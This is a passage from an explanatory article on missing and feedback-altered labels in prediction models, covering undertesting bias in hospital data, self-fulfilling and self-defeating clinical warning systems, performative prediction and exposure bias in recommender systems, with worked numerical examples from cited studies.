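Chang and colleagues found in a Boston hospital's records that Black patients were less likely than White patients to get several common tests, but the comparison did not account for how ill the patients were. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) examined about 878,000 emergency visits at that hospital and one in Michigan. It paired visits by Black and White patients with the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency).

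In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count before matching. After matching, the rates were 63.0% and 61.3%. Matched White patients were also more likely to have blood cultures, which sepsis definitions rely on (10.3%, compared with 9.5% of Black patients). Black patients were more likely to be tested for troponin, a marker of heart damage (19.3%, compared with 17.2% of White patients).

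If the matched patients were equally ill, the difference in blood cultures would lower the recorded rate of infection among Black patients by about 8%, far less than the halving in the example. Matching on the triage score would hide part of the gap if nurses rated equally ill Black patients as less urgent, but the results were similar when the researchers left the score out.

### Which way the error points

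Developers can also drop the untested patients from the training data. In the two-group example, 10% of the tested patients in each group have the disease, and dropping the untested patients works because doctors chose whom to test at random within each group. When doctors choose whom to test using information missing from the data, dropping untested patients can produce an error in the opposite direction.

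Suppose two groups of 100 patients have identical records, and half of each group looks ill to a doctor. The disease rate is 30% among those who look ill and 10% among the rest, so it is 20% in each group. Doctors test everyone in the first group, but in the second they test only those who look ill.

| What the model learns to predict | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Test result, among tested patients only | 20% | 30% |
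| Test result, with untested patients counted as healthy | 20% | 15% |
| The doctor's decision to test | 100% | 50% |

Doctors were more reluctant to test the second group. The model in the first row would give that group more tests than the other group, while the models in the other two rows would reproduce the effect of the doctors' reluctance.

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that this pattern holds generally under certain conditions. They assume that a decision maker estimates each person's chance of the outcome from recorded and unrecorded information, and selects people whose chance exceeds a threshold. A biased decision maker uses a different threshold for one group. The higher the threshold for testing a group, the sicker its tested members are compared with untested people who have the same records, so a model trained on the tested members assigns the whole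 group a higher risk. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. If developers instead label unselected people as not having the outcome, or train the model to predict the human decision, a higher threshold lowers the group's labels, and the model learns the bias.

A simulation illustrated the result with New York police data on more than 350,000 searches of pedestrians between 2008 and 2013. It treated the officers' stated reasons for a stop as unrecorded information, then deleted some searches to simulate different degrees of bias against Black pedestrians. As the simulated bias grew, the model trained on the results of searches put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained on the decision to search, or with unsearched people coded as carrying nothing, put more Black people in that half.

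The 30% in the table is also wrong, so the reversal is not a correction. It also depends on the unrecorded information. If patients in one group miss tests because they live far from a hospital, rather than because they look well, dropping the untested patients gives the right answer and there is no reversal. Rambachan and Roth add that other kinds of bias, such as stereotypes or less accurate judgements about one group, may lead to different results.

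### Guessing the missing results

Dropping untested patients can also discard most of the data. Chang and Wiens propose a method that keeps these patients and alternates between guessing their labels and refitting the model:

1. Train a disease model on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's chance of getting a test, using the features and the group.
3. Keep the results of tested patients, and give each untested patient the disease model's current estimate as a provisional label, such as 0.3.
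4. Refit the disease model on everyone, adding a penalty when a patient's estimated risk multiplied by the chance of a test does not fit the recorded label.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

The penalty lowers the estimates for untested patients, and most for the kinds of patient doctors usually test. Considered alone, an untested patient with a provisional label of 0.3 would drop to about 0.24 in one refit if the chance of a test had been 80%, but only to 0.29 if it had been 10%. This offsets the advantage that frequently tested groups have in the records.

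In the two-group example, if the features reveal the group, the procedure's estimates settle at about 18% for the first group and 17% for the second. The gap nearly disappears, but both estimates are well above the true 10% because the formula counts every positive test twice. The method is therefore suited to ranking patients, the task on which Chang and Wiens evaluated it. A hospital would need to rescale the estimates before using them as probabilities.

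In one set of simulations, doctors tested a quarter of the patients, and one group was half as likely as the other to be sick but twice as likely to be tested. Coding untested patients as healthy gave a typical AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.787 for the new method and 0.815 for training only on tested patients. The new method was more dependable when the researchers varied how the features related to the disease. Its AUC never fell below 0.768, while the AUC from training only on tested patients fell as low as 0.623. The new method also had the smallest typical difference in accuracy between the two groups.

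Chang and Wiens then used the records of 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture, so the sepsis labels were nearly complete. They hid labels according to invented testing policies and tried to recover the lost accuracy. Their method reached a typical AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the labels, and outperformed a model trained only on tested patients. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller differences between Black and White patients than their method did, though one of the three ranked patients worse than chance. Sepsis was hard to predict even with every label, which left little room for the methods to differ.

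The method cannot learn about patients whom doctors never test. It also assumes that the patient's group is the only factor outside the data that influences doctors' decisions.

### Testing for heart attack

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked heart artery after 2.9% of visits, using a stress test or catheterization, in which a cardiologist inserts an instrument into the arteries. The researchers counted a test as positive if it led to treatment, as 14.6% did. They trained a model on tested patients to predict a positive result from 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, then examined its predictions for patients left out of the training data.

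Over-testing was easier to establish because tested patients' outcomes were on record. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% of tests were positive, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. The average cost of testing looks reasonable at $89,714 per year of life gained, but 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year gained.

Under-testing was harder to show. Doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest risk band, but they may have had good reasons for not testing the others. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied 2,738 positive results among high-risk untested patients, about ten times the 266 that doctors found in the same sample. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. When they added electrocardiograms, which doctors see but research data usually lack, the estimated risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients.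 The original model had learned from patients whom doctors picked partly for worrying signs, so it overestimated the risk of the rest, as Rambachan and Roth's theory predicts.

The researchers therefore judged the untested patients by an outcome that did not require a test: a late diagnosis of heart attack, a dangerous heart rhythm or death within 30 days of the visit. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such an event exceeds 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all eligible untested patients, but 15.6% in the highest of ten risk bands and 6.8% in the next. Those two bands held less than 1% of untested patients. The true rates may be higher, because the hospital would not have recorded events other than deaths in patients who went elsewhere. This outcome suits only untested patients, because a test can lead to treatment that prevents the event.

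Doctors who suspect a heart attack order an electrocardiogram even for patients too frail for treatment, because it is cheap and guides other care. Some of the highest-risk untested patients did not get an electrocardiogram either, and 4.3% of them had an event. This suggests that frailty does not fully explain why doctors left high-risk patients untested.

For more direct evidence, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used differences between shifts as a substitute for random testing. Triage nurses influence whether a doctor orders a test, and the team on duty depends on when the patient arrives. For each patient, the researchers measured how readily patients were tested on that shift by using the testing rate among all the others. They compared patients from different shifts, adjusting for the hour, the day of the week, the time of year and predicted risk.

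On average, patients on shifts that tested more did no better over the following year. But among the highest-risk fifth of patients, the one-year death rate was about 2.5 percentage points, or about a third, lower on the shifts that tested most than on those that tested least.

This comparison assumes that shifts do not differ in any other way that affects survival. Patients' age, sex, race and income were similar across shifts, and predicted risk differed only slightly. A shift that tests more might also be more attentive in other ways, but Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that low-risk patients should then have benefited too. That argument is not conclusive, because attentive care may help the sickest patients most. The size of the problem is also uncertain. They estimate that the hospital should have added tests equal to between 15.6% and 99.5% of those it performed, depending on the assumptions.

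The doctors' mistakes followed a pattern that a model could copy. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than patients without it. Developers who coded untested patients as healthy would train their model to underestimate the risk of heart attack in patients without chest pain. Cutting the number of tests would not help much, because shifts that tested less did so for high-risk and low-risk patients alike. They tested 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3% on the shifts that tested most.

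### Limits from medical knowledge

Hospitals often know something about untested patients from outside their own records. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) uses two such facts to limit what the missing outcomes could be. The first is the prevalence of the disease, the share of the whole population that has it. The second is that doctors order tests mostly according to risk, so at least one feature, such as height in the case of cancer, should affect testing only through its effect on risk. This feature serves a purpose similar to that of the shadow variable that Bücker failed to find in the German credit data.

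A study of breast cancer in 54,746 British women aged 45 or under used a model that estimates disease risk and testing decisions together. The model includes a term for unrecorded information that affects both. Within ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those who had one received a cancer diagnosis. National statistics suggested an overall rate of 2%, which implies about 1% among the untested women.

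Without the prevalence figure, the model estimated that the risk of breast cancer first rose and then fell with age, which contradicts medical evidence. British screening starts at 50, and women who have a mammogram earlier tend to have a higher risk. With the prevalence figure, the estimated risk rose with age. Balachandar and colleagues checked the estimates against untested women who came back for a later visit. Cancer was 2.5 times as common in the fifth with the highest estimated risk (4.1%) as in the fifth with the lowest (1.6%).

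A prevalence figure is only as accurate as the survey or registry it comes from. If that source counts only diagnosed cases in a country that tests too little, the figure will be too low, and a model that uses it will still be biased by undertesting. In the two-group example, the hospital could infer from an overall rate of 10% that 80 of its 800 untested patients were sick, but not how many were in each group.

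Knowing how a disease develops can also help. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) treats a progressive disease as a series of hidden stages that test results reveal only occasionally. In simulations, the underdiagnosed group had 1.34 times as many cases as an uncorrected model predicted, but only 1.02 times as many as the corrected model predicted. In a case study of chronic kidney disease, the correction lowered the ratio of observed to predicted cases from 1.55 to 1.01 for patients without diabetes.

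### Measuring accuracy from selected results

When a model is evaluated only on recorded results, the error in its measured performance depends on which results are missing and which measure is used. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) simulated 10,000 patients and a model that estimated every risk correctly, then hid results in five ways. The table gives the AUC and the positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have the disease). With no results hidden, the AUC was 0.84 and the positive predictive value was 0.75.

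| Results on record | AUC | Positive predictive value | Estimated risks appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.84 | 0.75 | Correct |
| Mostly hard cases | 0.68 | 0.63 | Correct |
| Mostly easy cases | 0.91 | 0.85 | Correct |
| All healthy patients, half the sick | 0.84 | 0.61 | Too high |
| All sick patients, half the healthy | 0.84 | 0.86 | Too low |

Inverse propensity weighting recovered the true values in every row. Corbin and colleagues knew each result's chance of being recorded because they had set it. A hospital has to estimate these chances, and in the last two rows they depend on whether the patient has the disease, which the hospital doesn't know for untested patients.

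The second row can arise from a model that works as intended. Corbin and colleagues trained models on Stanford hospital records to predict the results of three common blood tests, so that an alert could flag tests predictable enough for doctors to skip. If doctors follow the alerts, the easy cases disappear from the records and the hospital evaluates the model on the hard ones that remain. In their simulated deployment, the measured AUC was up to 20% below the true one, which could lead a hospital to abandon a useful tool.

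One proposed correction is to withhold a small random share of the alerts. Suppose doctors order 1,000 tests, and the model predicts 600 of them with 95% accuracy and the other 400 with 65% accuracy, for an overall accuracy of 83%. If the alerts stop all 600 predictable tests, the measured accuracy is 65%. If the hospital withholds 5% of the alerts, doctors carry out 30 of the predictable tests, and counting each of those 20 times brings the measured accuracy back to 83%. Withholding fewer alerts avoids more tests but makes the estimate noisier.

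Some doctors will order a test despite an alert, which adds results at no extra cost. Corbin and colleagues recommend treating those results as missing, because the doctor may have overridden the alert for a reason that is not in the records. If the hospital uses only the results from withheld alerts, it knows exactly why each result exists. Withholding alerts leads to one avoidable blood test for every 20 that the model would have stopped.

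## Hospital warning systems: when acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Hospitals use warning systems to find patients who are about to become dangerously ill. A model uses vital signs and blood results to estimate the risk of an event such as septic shock or death, and alerts staff if the estimate reaches a threshold. The hospital sees whether each patient deteriorated, so labels are seldom missing. But staff act on the alerts, which can change whether a patient deteriorates and therefore the label.

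### A warning that cancels itself

Suppose 100 patients have similar records, and 40 of them would deteriorate without extra treatment. A model trained on older records correctly estimates their risk at 40%. The alarm threshold is 30%, so staff treat all 100. Treatment prevents half of the deteriorations, so the new records contain 20 deteriorations.

The hospital then retrains the model on the new records. The estimate falls to 20%, the alarms stop, and 40 of the next 100 patients deteriorate. Retraining again returns the estimate to 40% and restarts the alarms. As long as the hospital retrains on its latest records, the number of patients who deteriorate will alternate between 20 and 40 per 100.

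Every label in these records is correct, but 20% is the risk for patients who get treatment. To decide whom to treat, staff need to know the risk without treatment.

A hospital warning can make itself wrong when the response to it prevents the predicted event. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that predicts low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure holds, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model looks, and staff may stop trusting it. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If they usually do, a fall in accuracy may mean that the treatment is working.

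In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated the effect using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the models and how well the treatment worked. They set the models to catch 90% of the patients who would have the event, then measured specificity, the share of other patients whom the models did not flag.

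| What the simulated hospital did | Effect |
|---|---|
| Used a model that predicts death, then retrained it once | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Used a model that predicts kidney injury, then trained a new one that predicts death | The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Used both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The last two rows show that one model can distort the data another learns from. Kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing it also prevents some deaths. More patients whose records suggest a high risk of death then survive, and a new mortality model learns a weaker link between those records and death. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world".

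The damage depended on the simulated treatment effects and on how often clinicians followed the advice, which hospitals rarely know in advance. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting. They advise developers to simulate an updating plan at each hospital before using it, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). They also want hospitals to record when a prediction influenced a patient's care, because most remedies need that information.

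### False alarms that come true

A prediction can also cause the event it predicts. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die. The doctors trust it and switch the patient to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure. The patient then dies, and the prediction is recorded as correct.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, in which about 10% of patients had died. Whenever the model flagged a patient who had survived, they changed the label to death. They then updated the model on the altered labels and repeated the process. When the simulated clinicians followed every prediction, the false positive rate rose with each update, meaning the model flagged a growing share of the patients who would have survived with full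 treatment.

The rate rose even though the researchers reset the alarm threshold after every update to hold it at 20%. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive with full treatment. The model flags 180 of them (20%), and those 180 die in palliative care. The records then show 720 survivors. The hospital lowers the threshold to flag 20% of those 720, which adds 144 patients. The model now flags 324 of every 900 patients who could survive, or 36%. Another reset raises this to 49%.

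In this example, the model still ranks patients in the same order, so its AUC stays the same. Adam and colleagues found that a logistic regression's AUC likewise remained stable while its false positive rate climbed. Other measures look better as the model gets worse. If the model originally caught 70 of the 100 patients who would have died anyway, the records after one round contain 280 deaths, 250 of which the model had flagged, so the share of deaths it caught appears to have risen from 70% to 89%. Adam and colleagues propose treating such a jump after deployment as a warning sign of feedback.

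How the hospital updates the model also matters. The worst method made one small adjustment using only the latest batch of records. Refitting the model on only the past year of data was also among the worst, although earlier research on settings without feedback had recommended it for adapting quickly to change. The false positive rate rose least when each update included all the data, especially the original training records, whose labels the model could not have altered. In a test with random forests, which combine many decision trees, a model that was never updated did worse than one updated on clean labels, but better than one updated on labels affected by feedback.

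Sceptical clinicians slowed the feedback loop considerably. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same team, compared two ways of halving the errors that reach the records. Clinicians either corrected a random half of the mistakes of a model with a 20% false positive rate, or followed every prediction of a model with a 10% rate. The model deteriorated less when clinicians corrected it, probably because random corrections reach all kinds of patients, while the stricter threshold used to get a 10% rate removes only borderline mistakes. Simpler models also deteriorated less, because flexible models fit the false labels more closely.

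Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, in which clinicians don't see its predictions. A silent trial can't reveal this loop because the hidden predictions can't affect care. Both of the team's studies describe a worst case, in which acting on a false alarm always kills the patient.

### A harmful model that looks accurate

A self-fulfilling prediction can mislead a hospital even if the hospital never retrains its model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a cancer centre that wants to spare some dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with a good outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from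 the patients who would have benefited.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When the centre treats everyone, 60 of the first group and 50 of the second survive for six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the first group's survival, but only 30 of the second group survive without it. After the centre adopts the model and stops treating the second group, 20 more people die within six months. The survival gap between the groups widens from 10 percentage points to 30. This raises the model's AUC from 0.55 to 0.65, so the model would look better in an evaluation of its accuracy.

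A self-defeating model has the opposite problem, because its AUC can fall while patients do better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC implies when a hospital used to treat everyone or no one and the model has one yes-or-no feature:

| Whom the hospital now treats | Whom it treated before | If AUC rises, the model was | If AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
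| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table applies only when one group's treatment changed and the other's didn't. In the first row, patients with a good outlook get the same care as before, so the AUC can rise only if the others do worse. The proofs cover only cases where everyone was treated alike beforehand, which was seldom true in hospitals.

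Calibration is also an unreliable test. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40 of every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 40% have the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has changed no outcomes, because either treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. The useful alarm in the first example fails this test because it predicts a 40% risk of deterioration, but only 20% of patients deteriorate.

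They conclude that a cluster randomised trial provides the best evidence. Such a trial gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, and monitoring that would not detect the harm in the radiotherapy example.

Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction more extreme. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO and they die, and the retrained model predicts 0% for the next such patients. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital's records won't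 show it, because none of these patients will have received it.

Some predictions change how an outcome comes about but not the outcome itself. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, they have not caused the death, but they can no longer find out whether treatment would have worked. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts such cases as self-fulfilling too, because they also prevent doctors from learning.

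### What live systems have shown

There is much less evidence from working systems than from simulations. *From model failure to system harm* reports that a risk model used across the US Veterans Health Administration raised more false alarms over time and that its positive predictive value fell. Either alerts that prevented illness or unrelated changes in patients would produce this pattern, so the trend alone can't show which occurred. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), which examines the same model, names changes in patients and in how common the outcome is as two main causes of such decline. Successful prevention also makes the outcome less common, so the effect of the model's own alerts can be mistaken for an outside change.

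*Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* (2026) reports on a live model that predicted deaths after surgery. In a pilot, clinicians acted on its predictions and recorded what they did. The model's AUC was modestly but significantly lower than in the original study. The pilot covered only some of the cases, and the patients differed from those in the original data, so the study can't show how much of the drop came from the clinicians' actions.

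Retraining usually helps when predictions don't affect care. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated updating a model that predicts which children a hospital will admit. The model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024 without updates, but only to 0.838 with weekly retraining. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a similar model averaged 0.875 over six years without updates and 0.893 with retraining every six months. A hospital that freezes its model to avoid feedback gives up similar gains.

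### When retraining settles

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions a common mathematical form, under the name performative prediction. In the version that Valdrighi and colleagues set out, θ stands for a model's settings and ℓ(X, Y, θ) for its error on one case. D(θ) is the population, including its outcomes, that results when an institution uses the model. The performative risk is the model's average error on the population it produces:

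PR(θ) = E[ℓ(X, Y, θ)], with (X, Y) drawn from D(θ)

The model's settings affect both its predictions and the outcomes. Ordinary retraining does not account for the effect on outcomes. Each round finds the settings with the lowest error on the population that the last model produced.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A performatively stable model can differ from the optimal one. It has the lowest error on the population that its own deployment produced, so retraining on that population leaves it unchanged.

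Suppose the hospital replaces its alarm with a graded response, in which staff give more treatment the higher the estimate. For patients with an untreated risk of 40%, the deterioration rate is 40% minus half the estimate. If the model initially estimates 40%, then 20% of patients deteriorate, so the retrained estimate is 20%. Staff then give less treatment, and 30% deteriorate. With further retraining, the rate goes to 25%, then 27.5%, and the estimates eventually settle at 26.7%, which is the stable model's estimate.

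If the hospital measures error by squaring the difference between estimate and outcome, the optimal model gives an estimate of 32.5%. Only 23.75% of patients then deteriorate, so the estimate is almost nine points too high. But its average squared error is 0.189, compared with 0.196 for the stable model, because the extra treatment makes deterioration rarer and easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error. An estimate of 80% would prevent every deterioration in this example, but its error would be much larger.

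Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. ε is how far the population moves when the model changes by one unit, β is how much the slope of the error changes when the data change, and γ is how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the graded example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each round, from 13.3 points to 6.7 to 3.3.

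The threshold alarm breaks this condition. Raising the estimate from 29.9% to 30% cuts the deterioration rate from 40% to 20%, and no finite ε allows such a jump. No stable model exists either, because any estimate below 30% leads to a rate of 40% and any estimate of 30% or more leads to a rate of 20%. This is why the hospital in the first example keeps switching its alarms on and off.

If each extra point of estimated risk prevented more than one point of deterioration, the estimates in the graded example would swing further with every round of retraining. Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that a penalty on large predictions can stop this, provided that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. The penalty makes the predictions too small, but two rounds of retraining are enough to correct for that.

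The same calculation recovers the untreated risk. In the graded example, the estimate went from 40% to 20% and then to 30%. The 20-point fall in the estimate led to a 10-point rise in the next one, so each point of estimated risk prevents half a point of deterioration. Adding back the deterioration that the first estimate prevented gives 20% + 0.5 × 40%, or 40%. This works only if outcomes change linearly with the estimate and the response stays the same from round to round. An alarm with a threshold doesn't meet the first condition, and the second would fail if staff gradually lost trust in the model.

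### When outcomes are both changed and missing

These results assume that the institution records every outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues study what happens when it records outcomes only for the people its model accepts. In their extreme case, described in the opening section, everybody has a good outcome and nobody reacts to the model, yet retraining ends with a weight as far as possible from the right one.

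Each person has one feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of people and +1 for the other 10%. The model estimates the chance of a good outcome by applying the logistic curve to θx, with the weight θ between 0 and B, and accepts everyone for whom θx is at least 0. Raising θ above 0 improves the estimate for the smaller group but worsens it for the larger one, so training on full records would keep θ at 0. But when θ is positive, the model rejects the larger group and their outcomes are no longer recorded, so retraining pushes θ to B.

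If B is 5, the model then gives the accepted tenth a 99.3% chance of a good outcome and everyone else 0.7%, and its predictions fit its own records almost perfectly. The population never reacted, so ε is 0, and retraining on every outcome would have reached the right weight in one round.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose retraining against the worst case:

1. For accepted people, calculate the error from the recorded outcome as usual.
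2. For each rejected person, work out the lowest and highest plausible chance of a good outcome, l and u.
3. Charge the model for whichever of the two makes its error larger, using a smooth approximation.
4. Choose the settings with the lowest total error, use the new model, and repeat.

The charge in step 3 is ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)), where ℓ₀ is the model's error if the outcome is bad and Δ is the extra error if it is good.

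The method's main assumption, which concerns step 2, is that similar people have similar chances of a good outcome. Mansouri's limits on the outcomes of hidden cases compare odds instead. Here, the chance of a good outcome may differ by at most L for each unit of distance between two people's features. If L is 0.15 and an accepted person has a 60% chance, a rejected person one unit away has a chance between 45% and 75%. The range narrows as the institution accepts people more like the rejected ones.

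The method may not settle on one model, but in the long run it stays within a fixed distance of the stable model that full records would give. If one round of worst-case retraining differs from one round with every label by at most κ, that distance is at most κ/(1 − εβ/γ). When εβ/γ is 0.5, the bound is 2κ.

The worst-case method was tested in a lending simulation based on FICO data, with 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each. The model's estimates raised the credit scores of people who were more likely than not to repay and lowered everyone else's. The method had almost the same prediction error as a model with data on every outcome, and it ended closer to the stable model than any rival did, at a distance of 0.212. For rejected applicants, the average range of plausible repayment chances narrowed to between 16% and 24%. A rival that also used data from earlier rounds did no better than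 retraining on only the latest accepted applicants.

When the researchers set L 50% too high, the distance grew to 0.282. Setting it 50% too low reduced the distance to 0.159, but the true chances may then fall outside the assumed ranges, and the guarantee may fail. An institution with a fixed cutoff can't work out L from accepted people alone. In another test, the researchers estimated L from a small group of randomly accepted applicants, so the method still requires accepting some people at random.

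The main experiment also leaves out the effect that matters most in a hospital, which is that an alarm changes the chance of deterioration for patients with the same records. In the experiment, lending decisions changed people's credit scores but not the chance of repayment at a given score. The researchers extend the method to cases like the hospital's by widening the range for an outcome recorded under a very different model.

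### Recovering the untreated risk

To retrain its alarm safely, a hospital needs to know that the 100 patients in the first example have an untreated risk of 40%. The easiest source is its records from before it used the model, but pooling them with new records only delays the failure. Suppose it has 1,000 old records of similar patients, 400 of whom deteriorated. Each round adds 100 treated patients, 20 of whom deteriorate, so the pooled estimate drops below 30% after eleven rounds.

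The hospital could instead leave out the patients its model flagged when it updates the model. Adam and colleagues found that dropping all flagged patients from each update came closest to the best possible result, which they obtained by removing exactly the false labels. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes a milder version that gives less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. In both cases, the hospital learns little about new flagged patients, so if a better routine treatment cut their risk to 15%, the alarm would keep sounding for them.

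Another approach is to include treatment in the model and estimate each patient's risk with and without it, which Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention. This requires some untreated patients with records similar to those of treated patients, and it fails if staff choose whom to treat using information missing from the records. Suppose half of 100 flagged patients look ill and would deteriorate 60% of the time without treatment, compared with 20% for the others. Nurses treat only those who look ill, and treatment halves their risk to 30%. The records then show deterioration in 30% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones. A model trained on these records would estimate that treatment increases risk and that flagged patients have a 20% risk without treatment, when the true average is 40%. Data from a randomised trial would avoid this error.

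Comparing patients just above and just below the alarm threshold can partly substitute for a trial. Patients with estimated risks of 29% and 31% are nearly alike, but only the second group triggers the alarm, so a difference in their outcomes is probably due to the staff's response to the alarm. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this method, known as regression discontinuity, to models that keep updating. The method shows whether the alarm helps patients near the threshold, but not what would happen to high-risk patients without the alarm.

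*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a hospital keep a group of patients whose care the score doesn't guide, and retrain the model on them. Withholding Corbin and colleagues' alerts led to an avoidable blood test for some patients, but withholding the alarm here can leave patients without effective treatment. If the hospital withholds it for 10 of the 100 patients, and staff would not otherwise treat them early, about 4 of the 10 will deteriorate instead of 2. With so few patients, there is a 17% chance that the new estimate falls below 30%, which would stop the alarm for everyone. With 50 patients the chance is about 5%, but about 10 more people deteriorate than if the alarm had been used. The paper gives methods for calculating the best size for the group, and applies them to a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous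 complication of pregnancy.

Adam and colleagues doubt that hospitals would accept randomisation, since clinicians may stop trusting a model that treats two similar patients differently. But a hospital may already have suitable data from a trial of the treatment itself. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) point out that a trial's control group can be used to test how well a model predicts untreated outcomes. A trial also keeps the same number of staff at work, whereas pausing a treatment programme would mean reassigning its team. Chen and colleagues' method uses the treated group as well. It estimates each treated patient's risk without treatment from the control group, then reweights the treated patients to resemble those who would, or would not, have had the event untreated. In their experiments, this picked the better of two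 models more reliably than using the control group alone.

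## Recommender systems: feedback only on what was shown

A recommender system chooses which films, songs, products or jobs an online platform shows each user. It estimates how likely the user is to respond to each item, ranks the items and displays those at the top. The platform records clicks, views or purchases and regularly retrains the system on them. Because the training label is the user's response, it exists only for items the system displayed.

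Missing labels are easy to overlook in recommender data because a user who didn't click on a film may have ignored it or never seen it. A platform that treats both cases as lack of interest makes the same mistake as a hospital that records untested patients as healthy.

Most items in a recommender system's catalogue go unseen. Netflix offers about 7,000 titles in the United States, but the vast majority of viewing that starts from a recommendation comes from the 100 titles in the top left of the homepage, about 1.4% of the catalogue (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*).

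### Why displayed items keep their lead

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users and two films, and 300 users would click on each film if they saw it. The platform shows film A to 900 users and film B to 100, chosen at random, and records 270 clicks for A and 30 for B. If it then allocates displays in proportion to past clicks, A will again get about 90% of the displays and will again look nine times as popular as B in the new data.

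Both films have a click rate of 30%, so dividing clicks by displays would correct this if position did not also affect clicks. People look at the top of a list first. Under one common approximation, the item in position n gets n^(−0.8) times the clicks it would get in first place, which is 57% in second place and 16% in tenth. If the platform shows both films to everyone, with A first and B second, A gets 300 clicks and B about 172. B now appears less popular even per display, so it stays in second place.

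Researchers call these effects exposure bias and position bias. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes another form of exposure bias that comes from competition. An item that usually appears beside very popular alternatives gets fewer clicks than it would beside less popular ones, even if the system shows it just as often.

### Weighting each click by its chance of display

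*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) compares showing a user an item to giving a patient a drug. A platform sees users' responses only to the items they encountered, just as a doctor sees patients' responses only to the drugs they received. Medical statisticians already had a method for this problem, inverse propensity weighting, which also underlies the correction for patrol data.

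In the first example, dividing the clicks by the display rates gives 270 ÷ 0.9 = 300 for film A and 30 ÷ 0.1 = 300 for film B. The method works because a user who would click on B has a one-in-ten chance of seeing it and counts as ten people if they do, so each such user adds one to the total on average. Dividing B's 172 clicks in second place by 0.57 corrects for position in the same way and again gives about 300.

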